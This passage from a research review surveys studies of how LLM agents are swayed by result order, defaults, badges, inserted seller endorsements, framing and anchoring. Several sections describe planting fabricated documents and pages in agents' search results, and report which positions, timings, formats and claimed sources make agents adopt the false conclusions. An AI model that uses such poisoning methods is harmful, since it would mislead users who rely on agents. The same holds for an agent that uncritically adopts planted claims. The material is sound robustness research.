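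Newer models have overcome some of this weakness. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the relevant document appeared, even close to the model's input limit. Position still matters in other tasks. *BERAG* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, does much better when the right document is among the first four of 20. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), some recent models were less accurate on arithmetic word problems when these appeared in the middle of other text. When a second copy of the problem was added at the end of a context of about 8,000 tokens, all nine models tested came within 4 points of their accuracy for problems at the end. The models could therefore solve the problems, but the position in the middle had lowered their accuracy.

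*Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the pattern to training. Some tasks reward a model for recalling early information and others for recalling recent information, and a model that learns both kinds recalls information in the middle least well.

None of this explains Xiao and Yu's result, because an agent is very unlikely to overlook one of three nine-word snippets. The older research is about finding a single relevant passage. Weighing two contradictory passages is a different problem, and position can matter there even when the texts are short.

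In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested this with 920 yes-or-no health questions. For each question, six small open models read one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Accuracy averaged 82.5% when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second. Without any pages, the models averaged 82.4%. Reversing the order of the pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model.

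The averages hide some of those changes. Qwen3.5-9B lost only 2.1 points of accuracy when the incorrect page came first, but at least 11.4% of its answers changed, so many must have changed from wrong to right.

Han and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, so the model could not reason before answering. That may have made the effect larger, since Wadi and Ma found that position affected purchases mainly at low reasoning effort. But the evidence on health questions is mixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) also paired a helpful document with a harmful one and reports that their order made very little difference.

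### Studies in which rank hardly mattered

Deep-research agents run many searches and then write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents among these agents' search results. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a model invent a false conclusion and documents that supported it. For a question about simulating catalysts, for example, the documents described a nonexistent feature of the chemistry program Gaussian and claimed that 92% of research groups already used it. Zhu and colleagues measured the adoption rate, the share of final reports that endorsed the false conclusion.

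They tested two agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. Each search returned ten results by default, and up to three planted documents could appear in a run. The adoption rate averaged 66.2% when the planted documents were at the front of the list, 65.5% when they were ranked by relevance, and 64.5% when they were at the back. The rate varied by no more than 6 points for any combination of program and model. Each average comes from about 600 reports, so an average effect as large as most of those in Xiao and Yu's experiment is very unlikely here.

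The stage of the research at which the documents appeared mattered far more. The adoption rate was 40.5% when they appeared in the first search and 44.2% when they appeared in later ones, but it rose to 85.5% when Zhu and colleagues added them just before the agent began to write. In that condition, the documents were at the end of the last list of results, which is supposedly the weakest position. Agents that saw the false claim earlier had time to find information that displaced it.

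The format and source of the documents also changed the outcome. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when it appeared in a research paper, 53.0% for a blog, 44.0% for a news article and 37.5% for a social media post. Attributing it to a prestigious institution instead of an obscure one raised the rate from 46.2% to 61.0%. The papers were fabricated, and five models, including the three that ran the agents, had each classified them as misleading when asked to check them. Trusting a paper from a well-known institute more than a social media post is otherwise sensible.

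In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) took 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology and replaced some of the real Google results with fabricated pages that promoted an invented brand or service. Across all their attacks, the share of answers that recommended the invented brand or service ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

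Rank was tested only on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable of the 13 models, and results by rank are reported only for runs with three planted pages. When the pages seemed independent, the agent recommended the target in 77.3% of runs with the pages at the top of the list, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. When the pages cited one another, the figures were 69.0%, 64.3% and 65.1%. Neither set of differences is statistically significant.

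That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each figure comes from about 44 runs and the margin of error on the difference between two positions is nearly 20 points. The test could easily have missed an effect as large as those Xiao and Yu found for Haiku 4.5 or the Sonnet models. Zhu and colleagues provide much better evidence that rank can be unimportant.

### One false article at the top

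The largest effect is in *Synthetic Web*, for which Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated 15,476 articles across 77 invented websites and asked agents 587 questions about them. When a false article written for the question appeared at the top of the agent's first search, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% in normal searches to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. People who used the same search tool on 50 of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

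Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that the agents rely too much on top results, but their experiment cannot confirm this because the normal condition contained no persuasive false article at any rank. The drop therefore combines the effect of reading such an article with the effect of seeing it first. These effects can differ greatly in size. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, adding a single false document raised the adoption rate from 0% to 54.7%, while moving documents from the back of the list to the front raised it by 1.7 points.

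The agents' behaviour fits more than one explanation. In a typical failure, the agent was asked for the maximum penalty under an invented law. Several independent articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, but the top result was a false article that gave $8.7 million. GPT-4o opened only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence, which looks like trust in the top result. GPT-5 sometimes gave the same wrong answer after opening five or six articles, including true ones. In those runs, the false article may have been persuasive because it dismissed the true figure as a common mistake, and it might have had the same effect at any rank.

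### What could explain the disagreement

A larger search budget should weaken the effect of order, since an agent that reads everything has read the same documents whichever came first. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored each document from −1 to 1 according to which side of a question it supported. On questions from medical reviews, the average score of the documents an agent had read differed from the average of the whole collection by about 0.36 after one document and 0.17 after four.

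But a longer search doesn't necessarily undo the influence of the first results. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave a deep-research agent the same documents with either the supporting or the opposing ones ranked first. The average score of the first two documents it read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. Both versions of a run began with the same query, but by the fourth search the queries differed in 63.9% of pairs. An early document can suggest the next search, which then finds similar documents. These figures describe the evidence the agents read, not their final answers, so they show how order could change a conclusion but not how often it does.

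A high limit on tool calls also helps little if the agent stops well short of it. Shah and Ozgur allowed up to 100 rounds of calls, but GPT-5 made about 6.5 calls on average, whether or not the false article was present.

How easily an agent can read each result seems to matter at least as much as the number of calls. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, most results came with the text of the page, so the tenth page was as easy to read as the first. Zhu and colleagues wrote their false documents so that the snippet alone conveyed the false conclusion, which an agent could therefore pick up from the bottom of the list without opening anything. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, each full document used a third of the budget, and an agent that began at the top and stopped after one document had read only one side. This would explain the results for Opus 5, but not for MiniMax M2.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which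 usually read both sides.

For those two models, the balance of evidence may matter more. Xiao and Yu's first page held one document for each candidate, so a small advantage could decide the answer. In the other two rank tests, the planted documents often had no direct rival. Genuine pages are unlikely to mention a software feature that doesn't exist or warn against a newly invented brand, so moving such a claim down the list leaves it just as uncontested.

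The number of planted documents could also hide an effect of rank. If three of ten results are planted, an agent that reads several will probably read at least one, wherever they are ranked. Chen and colleagues found that the share of successful attacks rose from 39% with one apparently independent page to 55% with two and 77% with three, but in Zhu and colleagues' tests, one document already produced most of the effect. Neither team reports how rank affected the outcome with a single planted document, which would be the closest match to Xiao and Yu's experiment.

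Order may matter more when a model knows nothing about the subject, as in Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds, but lack of knowledge alone evidently does not produce an order effect. In *Navigating the Shift* (2026), researchers shuffled the snippets behind requests such as one for the best SUVs. Well-known products and companies moved by 2.3 places on average in the model's ranking, and obscure ones moved by 4.2. When the researchers told the model to use only the snippets, the obscure ones moved by just 0.5 places.

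Finally, an agent may have a good reason to favour the first result. Nobody told Xiao and Yu's agents that the list was not sorted by relevance, and a more relevant document may also be more reliable. Suppose that when the top two results disagree, the top one is right 55% of the time. An agent with no other evidence, and no option to decline, should then always choose the top one. Swapping the results would change every answer, so a large position effect in a forced choice is compatible with correctly treating rank as a weak clue. The agent's stated confidence would be a better measure of how much weight it gives to rank, because in this example it should be close to 55%.

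How strongly rank counts as evidence also depends on where the list comes from. *Make Position Uninformative* shows that the best strategy a model can learn depends on how its training data is ordered. It should ignore position if irrelevant documents appear in random order, but discount the early places if the most misleading documents tend to come first, as they can when a search engine sorts by similarity to the question. A model that has learned to trust the top of one kind of list can therefore be wrong about another, particularly if someone has paid or cheated to reach the top. Even then, an agent can find the right answer by comparing sources, without relying on rank. In Shah and Ozgur's example, only the top article gave the false penalty, while at least four independent articles gave the correct one.

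## Do defaults, badges and highlighted facts sway agents more than people?

A shop or a tool can not only order its options but also single one out by preselecting it, recommending it or giving it a badge. People respond to such cues too, so to find out whether agents are unusually easy to steer, researchers need to give people and agents the same task. Cherep and colleagues have done this with a game and with an online shop. Every choice in the game earns a definite number of points, so we can tell whether following a cue was a good idea. The shop is more realistic than the game, but nobody can say for certain which product an agent should have bought.

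### A game with hidden prizes

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths published the game in 2023 to study how nudges work on people. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a kind of prize. Each kind of prize is worth a stated number of points, and these values always add up to 30. The cells give the number of prizes of each kind in each basket, from 0 to 10 with an average of 5, but they start out hidden. Revealing a cell usually costs 2 points. The player reveals as many cells as they like, picks a basket and earns

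earnings = sum of (value of prize × number in basket) − cost of revealed cells

Suppose prize A is worth 23 points and prize B is worth 7. A player who reveals three cells and picks a basket with five A prizes and four B prizes earns 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 − 6 = 137 points. A random pick earns 30 × 5 = 150 on average, so this player was unlucky. The best achievable average is about 184.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) turned the game into a text table, with question marks for the hidden cells, and gave eight models tools to reveal cells and choose a basket. It compared the models' choices with those of the original human players. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since superseded all eight.

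In half of the games with defaults, the player could accept a recommended basket before revealing anything. The stated reason for the recommendation was that this basket pays the most if all prizes are equally valuable, but it may not be the best when the values differ. With the values above, a basket of 13 prizes (four A and nine B) pays 155 points, while a basket of 12 (seven A and five B) pays 196.

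People chose the default basket 88% of the time when it was recommended, up from 51% when there was no recommendation. With a recommendation, the rate rose to 100% for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini, 99% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 94% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate, at around 90%. Unless it had seen examples of human play, Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the initial offer, but it then often picked the same basket anyway.

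Another version of the game suggested a random basket and revealed one of its cells for free, with a message such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" People took 37% of the suggestions made at the start of a game. Every model took more, from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. When the suggestion came after the player had already picked a basket, people took 34%. Most models again took more, but Gemini 1.5 Flash took only 13% and o3-mini 15%, even though the timing doesn't affect how good a random basket is.

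The highlighting version cut the cost of revealing cells in one random row from 3 points to 1. Strictly speaking, this is a discount, because it changes what the player pays, but it is not always worth taking. Suppose the prizes are worth 2, 18 and 10 points and the discount applies to the 2-point prize. A cell usually holds 3 to 7 prizes, so revealing a discounted cell will typically change the player's estimate of a basket's value by no more than 4 points. Revealing a cell in the 18-point row can change it by 36 points and costs only 2 points more.

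In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), the published version of this research, people started in the discounted row 94% of the time when it held the most valuable prize and 57% of the time when it did not. When a different row was more valuable, Gemini 1.5 Pro still started in the discounted row in 100% of games, o3-mini in 93%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 91% and GPT-4o in 83%. Claude 3 Haiku, by contrast, started there only 1% of the time even when it was the best place to begin.

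### When following the cue cost points

When offered a default, people earned 175 points on average, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku each earned exactly 179.54. The identical scores suggest that all four models accepted every default without revealing a cell. This looks like the clearest case of blind obedience, but always accepting the default worked at least as well as what people did. People also accepted good and bad defaults at the start about equally often, so they were not much better than the models at telling them apart.

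The high acceptance rates in this game are not evidence that accepting the default hurt the agents' results. But Cherep and colleagues argue correctly that a calibrated player should still look at whether the default is attractive, for instance by checking a few cells when one prize is worth far more than the rest. An agent that never checks would do badly in a game with worse defaults.

The suggestions provide better evidence. Some were worth taking. If A prizes are worth 19 points each and B prizes 11, a basket with eight A prizes and the average five B prizes is worth 8 × 19 + 5 × 11 = 207 points. If the free cell shows five B prizes instead, the suggested basket is no better than a random one. A good player would take the first suggestion and treat the second basket like any other. Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned 171 points, the same as people. With suggestions, whether early or late,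 it earned no more than 159, while people stayed at 171 or 172. Since these games had the same kinds of prizes and often an extra basket to choose from, the suggestions most likely caused GPT-4o's lower score.

The right nudge can also help in this game. In a final version, the player started with six cells already revealed. Three were always random, and the other three were random, had the most extreme values, or were chosen by a mathematical model of human search as the most useful to a person. People earned 163, 170 and 174 points respectively. With the cells chosen by the mathematical model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 176 points and o3-mini earned 180, while Gemini 1.5 Pro earned 170, up from 152 with random cells. Six cells were always revealed, so these models must have benefited from what the cells contained. GPT-4o mini earned between 130 and 138 points whichever cells it saw, which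 is less than a random pick would earn, partly because it spent points revealing far too many others.

### Stronger models come closer to people

The published version extended the game to 14 models. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in how often they took defaults or suggestions, or started in the discounted row. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on defaults and suggestions, but started in the discounted row in 86% of the games where another row was more valuable. GPT-5 Mini, released alongside GPT-5, still accepted 99% of defaults and started in the wrong row 95% of the time.

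The gap between agents and people therefore depends partly on how much a model reasons before acting, as position effects also seem to. Cherep and colleagues also revised the human figures to 35% for early suggestions and 25% for late ones, so the people were somewhat more sensitive to timing than first appeared.

Agents will keep encountering such cues even on honest websites. In an interview in Dolan (2026), *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, Cherep said that developers may be able to detect and remove attacks, but that nudges are an ordinary part of any environment where someone makes a choice.

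### Shopping on edited web pages

Cherep and colleagues built ABxLab, a proxy between a website and an agent, to study more ordinary decisions. When the agent requests a page, the proxy fetches it, edits the code and passes on the result. It can change a price or a rating, or insert a sentence below a product's title. Researchers can therefore run experiments on an existing website without building a copy.

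In the main experiment, the agent starts with two product pages open in separate tabs and has up to ten actions to put "the best product" in the cart. The products in each pair belong to the same category, their ratings differ by at most 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the more expensive one costs at most 50% more. The team excluded products whose titles already contained phrases such as "top-rated". They tested 17 models with these pairs, then with pairs that had identical ratings, and finally with the same pairs after the proxy also made the prices equal. These and some smaller experiments came to over 80,000 trials.

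The table gives results in percentage points for eight of the models and for people. A contrast of 60 points for the inserted sentence means that, in an otherwise even pair, the product with the sentence is chosen about 80% of the time and its rival 20%. Negative sentences, such as one saying that a newer version exists, count in favour of the rival.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, ratings equal | Sentence | Sentence, ratings equal | Sentence, ratings and prices equal |
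|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | +7.8 | +9.0 | +13.3 | +0.7 | −8.0 | −5.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5.2 | +64.7 | +30.2 | +93.2 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +9.7 |
| o4-mini | +11.1 | +81.2 | +12.4 | +55.5 | +8.5 | +20.7 | +38.5 |
| o3 | +13.4 | +77.6 | +15.2 | +83.3 | +7.7 | +18.7 | +48.4 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +75.5 | +13.4 | +21.7 | +53.3 |
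| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +20.4 | +37.2 | +43.8 | +55.9 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | +33.8 | +31.9 | +53.1 | +30.7 | +34.4 | +62.1 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | n/a | +9.9 | n/a | n/a |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the product it saw first, so nothing else could influence it much. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to buy the product it saw second, and ratings, prices and sentences also had little effect on its choices. A model can therefore seem immune to persuasion because it barely compares the products.

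The wording of the sentence mattered a great deal. Averaged over all models, the most effective sentence called the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second, and the claim that the product was a best seller came third. The order was the same in all three sets of pairs.

"Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is hardly a nudge, since it gives the customer a second product at no extra cost. A rational shopper should value the offer, but more for biscuits than for a virtual reality headset, because most people need only one headset. The agents distinguished only weakly between consumable and durable goods. With equal ratings and prices, the offer had an effect of 58 points for consumables and 49 points for durables.

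### Why equal products magnify the effect

For most models, the inserted sentence had a much larger effect when the ratings and prices were equal. The contrast for o3 rose from 8 points to 48, and GPT-5's rose from 13 to 53. Cherep and colleagues take this as a sign that agents follow a ranked list of rules: buy the product with the higher rating; if the ratings are equal, buy the cheaper one; if the prices are equal too, buy the one with the endorsement. An agent that follows such a list uses the endorsement only when the ratings and prices are equal.

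But an agent that weighs all the attributes together would also respond more strongly to a sentence when the products are equal. Suppose it scores each product and chooses between two of them with the logit formula that Allouah and colleagues used, and that an endorsement adds 2 to a product's score. If the products are otherwise equal, the endorsement raises the product's chance from 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 points. If the rival is ahead by 4, the endorsement raises the chance from 2% to 12%, a gain of 10 points, even though the agent gives it the same weight.

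Varying the size of the price difference is a better way to test whether an agent weighs attributes or follows a rule. An agent that weighs attributes should respond more to a large discount than a small one, while an agent following a rule such as "buy the cheaper one" should respond to both equally. In a further experiment with six models, a product was more likely to be chosen once it was clearly cheaper than its rival, but further price cuts added little. This fits a rule better, though not conclusively, because an agent that weighs attributes also stops responding to price cuts once it is almost certain to buy the cheaper product. When the task stated a preference, such as a tight budget, the agents also chose largely on the preferred attribute and gave little weight to the others.

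The ranked list describes some models much better than others. Llama 4 Maverick fits it well. Ratings mattered most, price decided almost everything when ratings were equal, and the sentence had only a modest effect even when nothing else on the list separated the products. Claude Sonnet 4 does not fit, because the sentence shifted its choices by 37 points even when ratings and prices differed. The effect of price also fell when ratings were equal, whereas it would have risen if the model followed the list. Cherep and colleagues had another model read the agents' written reasoning, and the full sequence of rules was hard to find there too, although the agents tended to mention the attributes that influenced them most.

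Equal ratings and prices also increased order effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no preference between the first and second product in the original pairs, but it favoured the second by 47 points when ratings and prices were equal. Most of the other models also leaned towards the second. The set-up may explain this, because the task told agents to visit both tabs and avoid unnecessary actions. An agent that has just read the second page and sees no difference between the products can save a step by buying the second instead of switching tabs to buy the first.

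### Is it a mistake to trust an endorsement?

One could object that these agents did what any sensible shopper would do. If two pairs of headphones have the same price and rating, a respected reviewer's recommendation is a reason to buy the recommended pair. As with two conflicting search results, even a weak reason can justify choosing the same option every time. By this standard, a contrast of 100 points would be correct, and GPT-4o's 62 would be too low.

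The objection rules out the simplest reading of the results, that a large effect must be a bias. The experimenters assigned the endorsements at random, so they were false, but the agents had no way of knowing this. A large effect when options are tied also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent gives the cue much weight. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that a cue can determine almost every choice between equally priced products and still be worth a price difference of only about 2%.

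However, products with equal ratings and prices can still suit different people. One pair in the experiment matched noise-cancelling headphones for children and adults with an office headset that had a microphone and a USB adapter. A careful shopper would ask what the customer wanted the product for, but the agents could not ask and had no information about the customer. Requiring them to name "the best product" anyway makes an endorsement look more decisive than it would be in practice. When the task said that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the endorsements had almost no effect.

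The effect is harder to justify in the original pairs, where the sentence competed with real differences in rating and price. It still shifted the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 by 30 to 37 points. This could be reasonable if the endorsement was worth more than a few points of rating, but it was an unsourced line of text below the product's title, and the seller could have written it. Adding such a line costs almost nothing, so if agents reliably reward it, many sellers will add one. The line then stops being evidence of quality, so a policy that works when sellers are honest fails once they notice it.

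The basket game avoids most of this dispute because it has a correct way to play. A player can work out from the free cell whether a suggested basket is promising, and GPT-4o's lower earnings indicate that it often followed suggestions it should have ignored. This is stronger evidence of bias than any of the shop results, but it comes from an old model. The strongest models in the later version of the game matched people's earnings.

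### How far the comparison with people goes

The human figures for the shop come from 30 people recruited online, who made 50 choices each. They saw only the original pairs, so the human effect of 10 points is comparable with GPT-4o's 31 points on those pairs, but not with its 62 points on pairs with equal ratings and prices, where the effects on agents were largest.

The sample is also small. In people, only the sentences had a statistically significant effect, and it came mostly from the Wirecutter one. The effect of a lower price was 9.4 points but not significant, which suggests a margin of error of about that size. People's true sensitivity to price could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to almost 20 points. That range includes the 15 points for o3, so the data do not show that o3 is more sensitive to price than people are when ratings differ. Several models are almost certainly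 more sensitive to ratings than people are, since the contrast was over 60 points for those models and 5 for people.

Even with a larger sample, it would be hard to compare a group of people with a single model, because averaging across people can hide the rules each one follows. If half the participants always bought the cheaper headphones and the other half always bought the more expensive ones because they expected better quality, each person would be following a rigid rule, but the average effect of price would be zero. A model that makes the same 1,500 choices is more like one person answering repeatedly, so its average reflects the full effect of its rules. The experiment establishes that the agents' choices are more uniform than those of a group of people, but not whether a typical person is less rigid than a typical model.

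Field studies offer some support for modest effects in people. Cherep and colleagues cite an experiment at the furniture shop Wayfair where an extra half star raised sales by about 5%, and reviews that typically put the average effect of nudges at 6% to 9%. But people are sometimes easier to sway. Cherep and colleagues also cite a study of choices between two items that found order effects of around 30%.

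Offering only two products may exaggerate the effect of a cue. In a smaller test with 20 sets of three products, the sentence raised the chance of a purchase by 25 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.5 for GPT-5. The effects for o3 and Llama 4 Maverick were too small to distinguish from zero. Having the highest rating raised the chance by between 74 and 98 points. On a realistic page with many products of different quality, a badge would probably have less influence on the purchase, except among the few products at the top.

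### Defaults in newer models

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) found that defaults and social cues still influence agents running on newer models. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, they report this effect in a simulated grocery store for six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested how much the wording of a default matters. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, played a game in which four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. The group does best when each player takes about 11, but self-interested players take about 18. The prompt included a pre-filled number of tokens for the model to take that round and told the model it could change the number. The experimenters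 then recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible answer.

One of the defaults was 26, which no theory of the game supports. Unlike the default in the basket game, it came with no reason to think it was a good choice. GPT-5.1 still chose it with a probability of 98% when the prompt described the value as pre-selected. For GPT-5.4, the probability was 27% with that wording, but 88% when the prompt said that the value "has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another". The default of 26 had no effect on Llama 3.3 under any wording. But when the default was 18, Llama 3.3 chose it with a probability of 99% under the original wording and zero when it was told to select whatever number it preferred.

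In a game where players take from a common fund, a default made models more likely to choose the default value by 42 to 70 percentage points, depending on the sentence used, averaged over all models and defaults. In a second game, where players contribute to a common fund, the increase was 15 to 43 points. GPT-5.4 followed defaults strongly in the first game and hardly at all in the second, while Llama 3.3 did the opposite.

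Montero-Porras and colleagues switched reasoning off for the GPT models and told all the models to answer without explanation, so an agent that reasons before acting may be harder to sway. A line announcing how much the model will take this round could also be read as an instruction, and the experiment cannot rule out that the models were obeying it. An agent filling in a form faces the same ambiguity, because a number already in a field may be the user's own choice, a recommendation or something a programmer typed in to test the page.

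## Do wording and stray numbers shift an agent's judgement?

Much of a tool's output reports information, such as a delivery record, a refund rule or an average price, without appearing to propose an answer as a pre-filled number on a form does. The formatter still has to choose the words and decide which other numbers to print nearby. Researchers have tested whether such choices change what language models conclude, but most of them varied the prompt rather than a tool's output. Applying their results to agents therefore requires assuming that models respond similarly to tool outputs.

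### One vote described in two ways

A rewording preserves the facts if a reader can derive each version from the other. Suppose a tool that checks suppliers returns either "188 of 200 deliveries arrived on time" or "12 of 200 deliveries arrived late". If every delivery arrived, a reader can get from either sentence to the other by subtraction. If some went missing, the reader can't work out either count from the other, so the sentences are no longer equivalent.

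Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, used a more complicated pair. Everybody votes for option A or option B. In the first description, people who choose A survive, and people who choose B die if less than half of the voters choose B. In the second, people who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Ignoring an exact tie, both descriptions lead to the same outcomes:

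| Your vote | Most people choose A | Most people choose B |
|---|---|---|
| A | You survive | You survive |
| B | You die | You survive |

Wang and Zhang gave each description 20 times to each of 82 models from 11 families. The models had no tools and could answer only "A" or "B". They chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first description and 68.8% of responses to the second. The share rose from 0% to 100% for the Mistral models and from 0% to 85% for the Llama models, but only from 25% to 35% for the DeepSeek models. The Claude models gave no valid answer in at least a quarter of their responses, but when they did answer, they always chose A under the first description and B under the second.

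The 64.5-point gap is very large, but the two descriptions differ in more than tone. The first leaves out that people who choose B survive if they are in the majority, and the second leaves out that people who choose A survive if A wins. A model has to infer the missing case, and the second description explicitly links only B to survival. Some of the gap may therefore come from models that failed to make that inference.

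The best vote also depends on how other people vote. If a description makes B look attractive to everyone who reads it, B becomes a safer choice, so a voter who responds to the wording may be correctly predicting the other votes. Most tool outputs don't have this complication. For example, a refund rule is worth the same to a traveller however other travellers read it.

### How often a plain paraphrase changes the answer

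Models sometimes change their answer after any rewording at all, which is a problem for every framing experiment. To control for this, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (*Framing Matters*, 2026) compared slanted rewordings of dilemmas with neutral paraphrases. They assembled 24,070 two-option dilemmas about medical triage, court cases, moral conflicts and personal obligations. One slanted version described the situation in terms of values that favoured the option the model had not chosen. Another gave that option short-term consequences and the other option long-term ones. A third described the unchosen option more vividly, so that "censor the post" became "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

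The table shows how often three small models changed their decision after each reframing, followed by the rate for a plain paraphrase.

| Reframing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% vs 18.0% | 36.3% vs 21.4% | 47.2% vs 21.5% |
| Time horizon | 30.2% vs 23.3% | 23.0% vs 15.9% | 37.9% vs 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% vs 18.5% | 8.6% vs 11.3% | 14.0% vs 14.0% |

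The vivid wording changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did. Compared with a paraphrase, the value-laden wording raised the flip rate by 15 to 26 percentage points, and the time horizon raised it by 7 to 18. The paper's headline flip rate of 28.6% is the Llama model's average over the three reframings, and it includes changes that a paraphrase would also have caused.

Even the added points may overstate the effect of wording alone. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The rewrite leaves out that the ideology is harmful, which is a good reason to reconsider censoring the post. Changing "in the long run" to "right now" also changes when a consequence happens. Hwang and colleagues used a language model to check that each rewrite preserved the facts, and its scores were high and broadly agreed with human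 ratings. But some of these pairs fail a stricter test, which requires that each version can be derived from the other.

### A stable choice with unstable probabilities

Both studies recorded which option a model chose. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* also examined how strongly a model favoured its choice. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that makes fast decisions for other software. Jev returns a probability for each option, rather than text, and selects the most probable one.

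One of their tests was Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which far fewer people choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as deaths rather than lives saved. Jev chose the certain option in all 500 runs with the gain wording and in 485 of 500 with the loss wording. All 15 exceptions occurred when the risky option was listed first. Judged by its choices alone, Jev appears almost immune to framing.

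The probabilities changed far more. The loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points on average. Jev's reported confidence fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%. With two options, this confidence is calculated as

confidence = 2 × (probability of the chosen option) − 1

so the probability of the chosen option fell from about 95% to about 60%. The certain option still won, but by a much smaller margin.

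When wording shifts a model's probability for an answer, the effect depends on what the software does with the result. If the software only carries out the chosen option, the wording makes almost no difference. But Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer service system that handles a request automatically when the probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a human. Under that rule, a fall from 83% to 77%, or from 95% to 60%, sends the request to a human even though the model's preferred answer stays the same. A test should therefore measure the output that the software uses. Researchers can also express the effect of a gain or loss wording as the price difference that would offset it.

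The direction of the effect wasn't stable either. In an adapted version of the problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs, and the loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by 11 points. This is the opposite of what happened in the famous problem, where Jev took more risks under the loss wording, as people usually do. Memory of the famous problem might explain the difference, but the experiment does not test this. Jev showed a similar contrast when asked whether two things together can be more probable than one of them alone. It answered the classic version correctly in all 500 runs and an adapted version wrongly in all 500. Results from well-known psychology problems may therefore be poor predictors of how a model will respond to the wording of a hotel's refund rule.

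### How to measure the pull of a number

In a standard anchoring experiment, researchers randomly divide their subjects into groups, show one group a high number and another a low one, and ask everyone for the same estimate. The anchoring index compares the gap between the estimates with the gap between the numbers:

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

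In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, anchors of 65 and 10 led to median estimates of 45 and 25. The index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the median, and an index of 1 means the median estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

A third group that sees no number shows how much each anchor shifted the estimates. If this group's median estimate were 25, the low anchor would have had no effect and the high anchor would account for the whole gap. If it were 35, both anchors would have shifted the estimates equally. The index is 0.36 in either case, so it can't separate the effects of the two anchors.

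### Related and unrelated numbers

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors and tests 11 models on it. In 60 of the questions, the anchor is a possible answer. For example, the model first decides whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the number. In the other 40, the anchor is irrelevant. For example, the model reads "The slot machine stopped on 114" and then gives the weight of a pelican in kilograms. Most models answered each question 100 times in each condition, but Qwen3-235B gave only 30 answers to each question of the first kind.

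For the first kind of question, the average index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B. Huang and colleagues cite human studies with values of about 0.4 to 0.6, and six of the 11 models were within or above that range. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. This threshold is demanding enough that the wheel-of-fortune experiment would not meet it.

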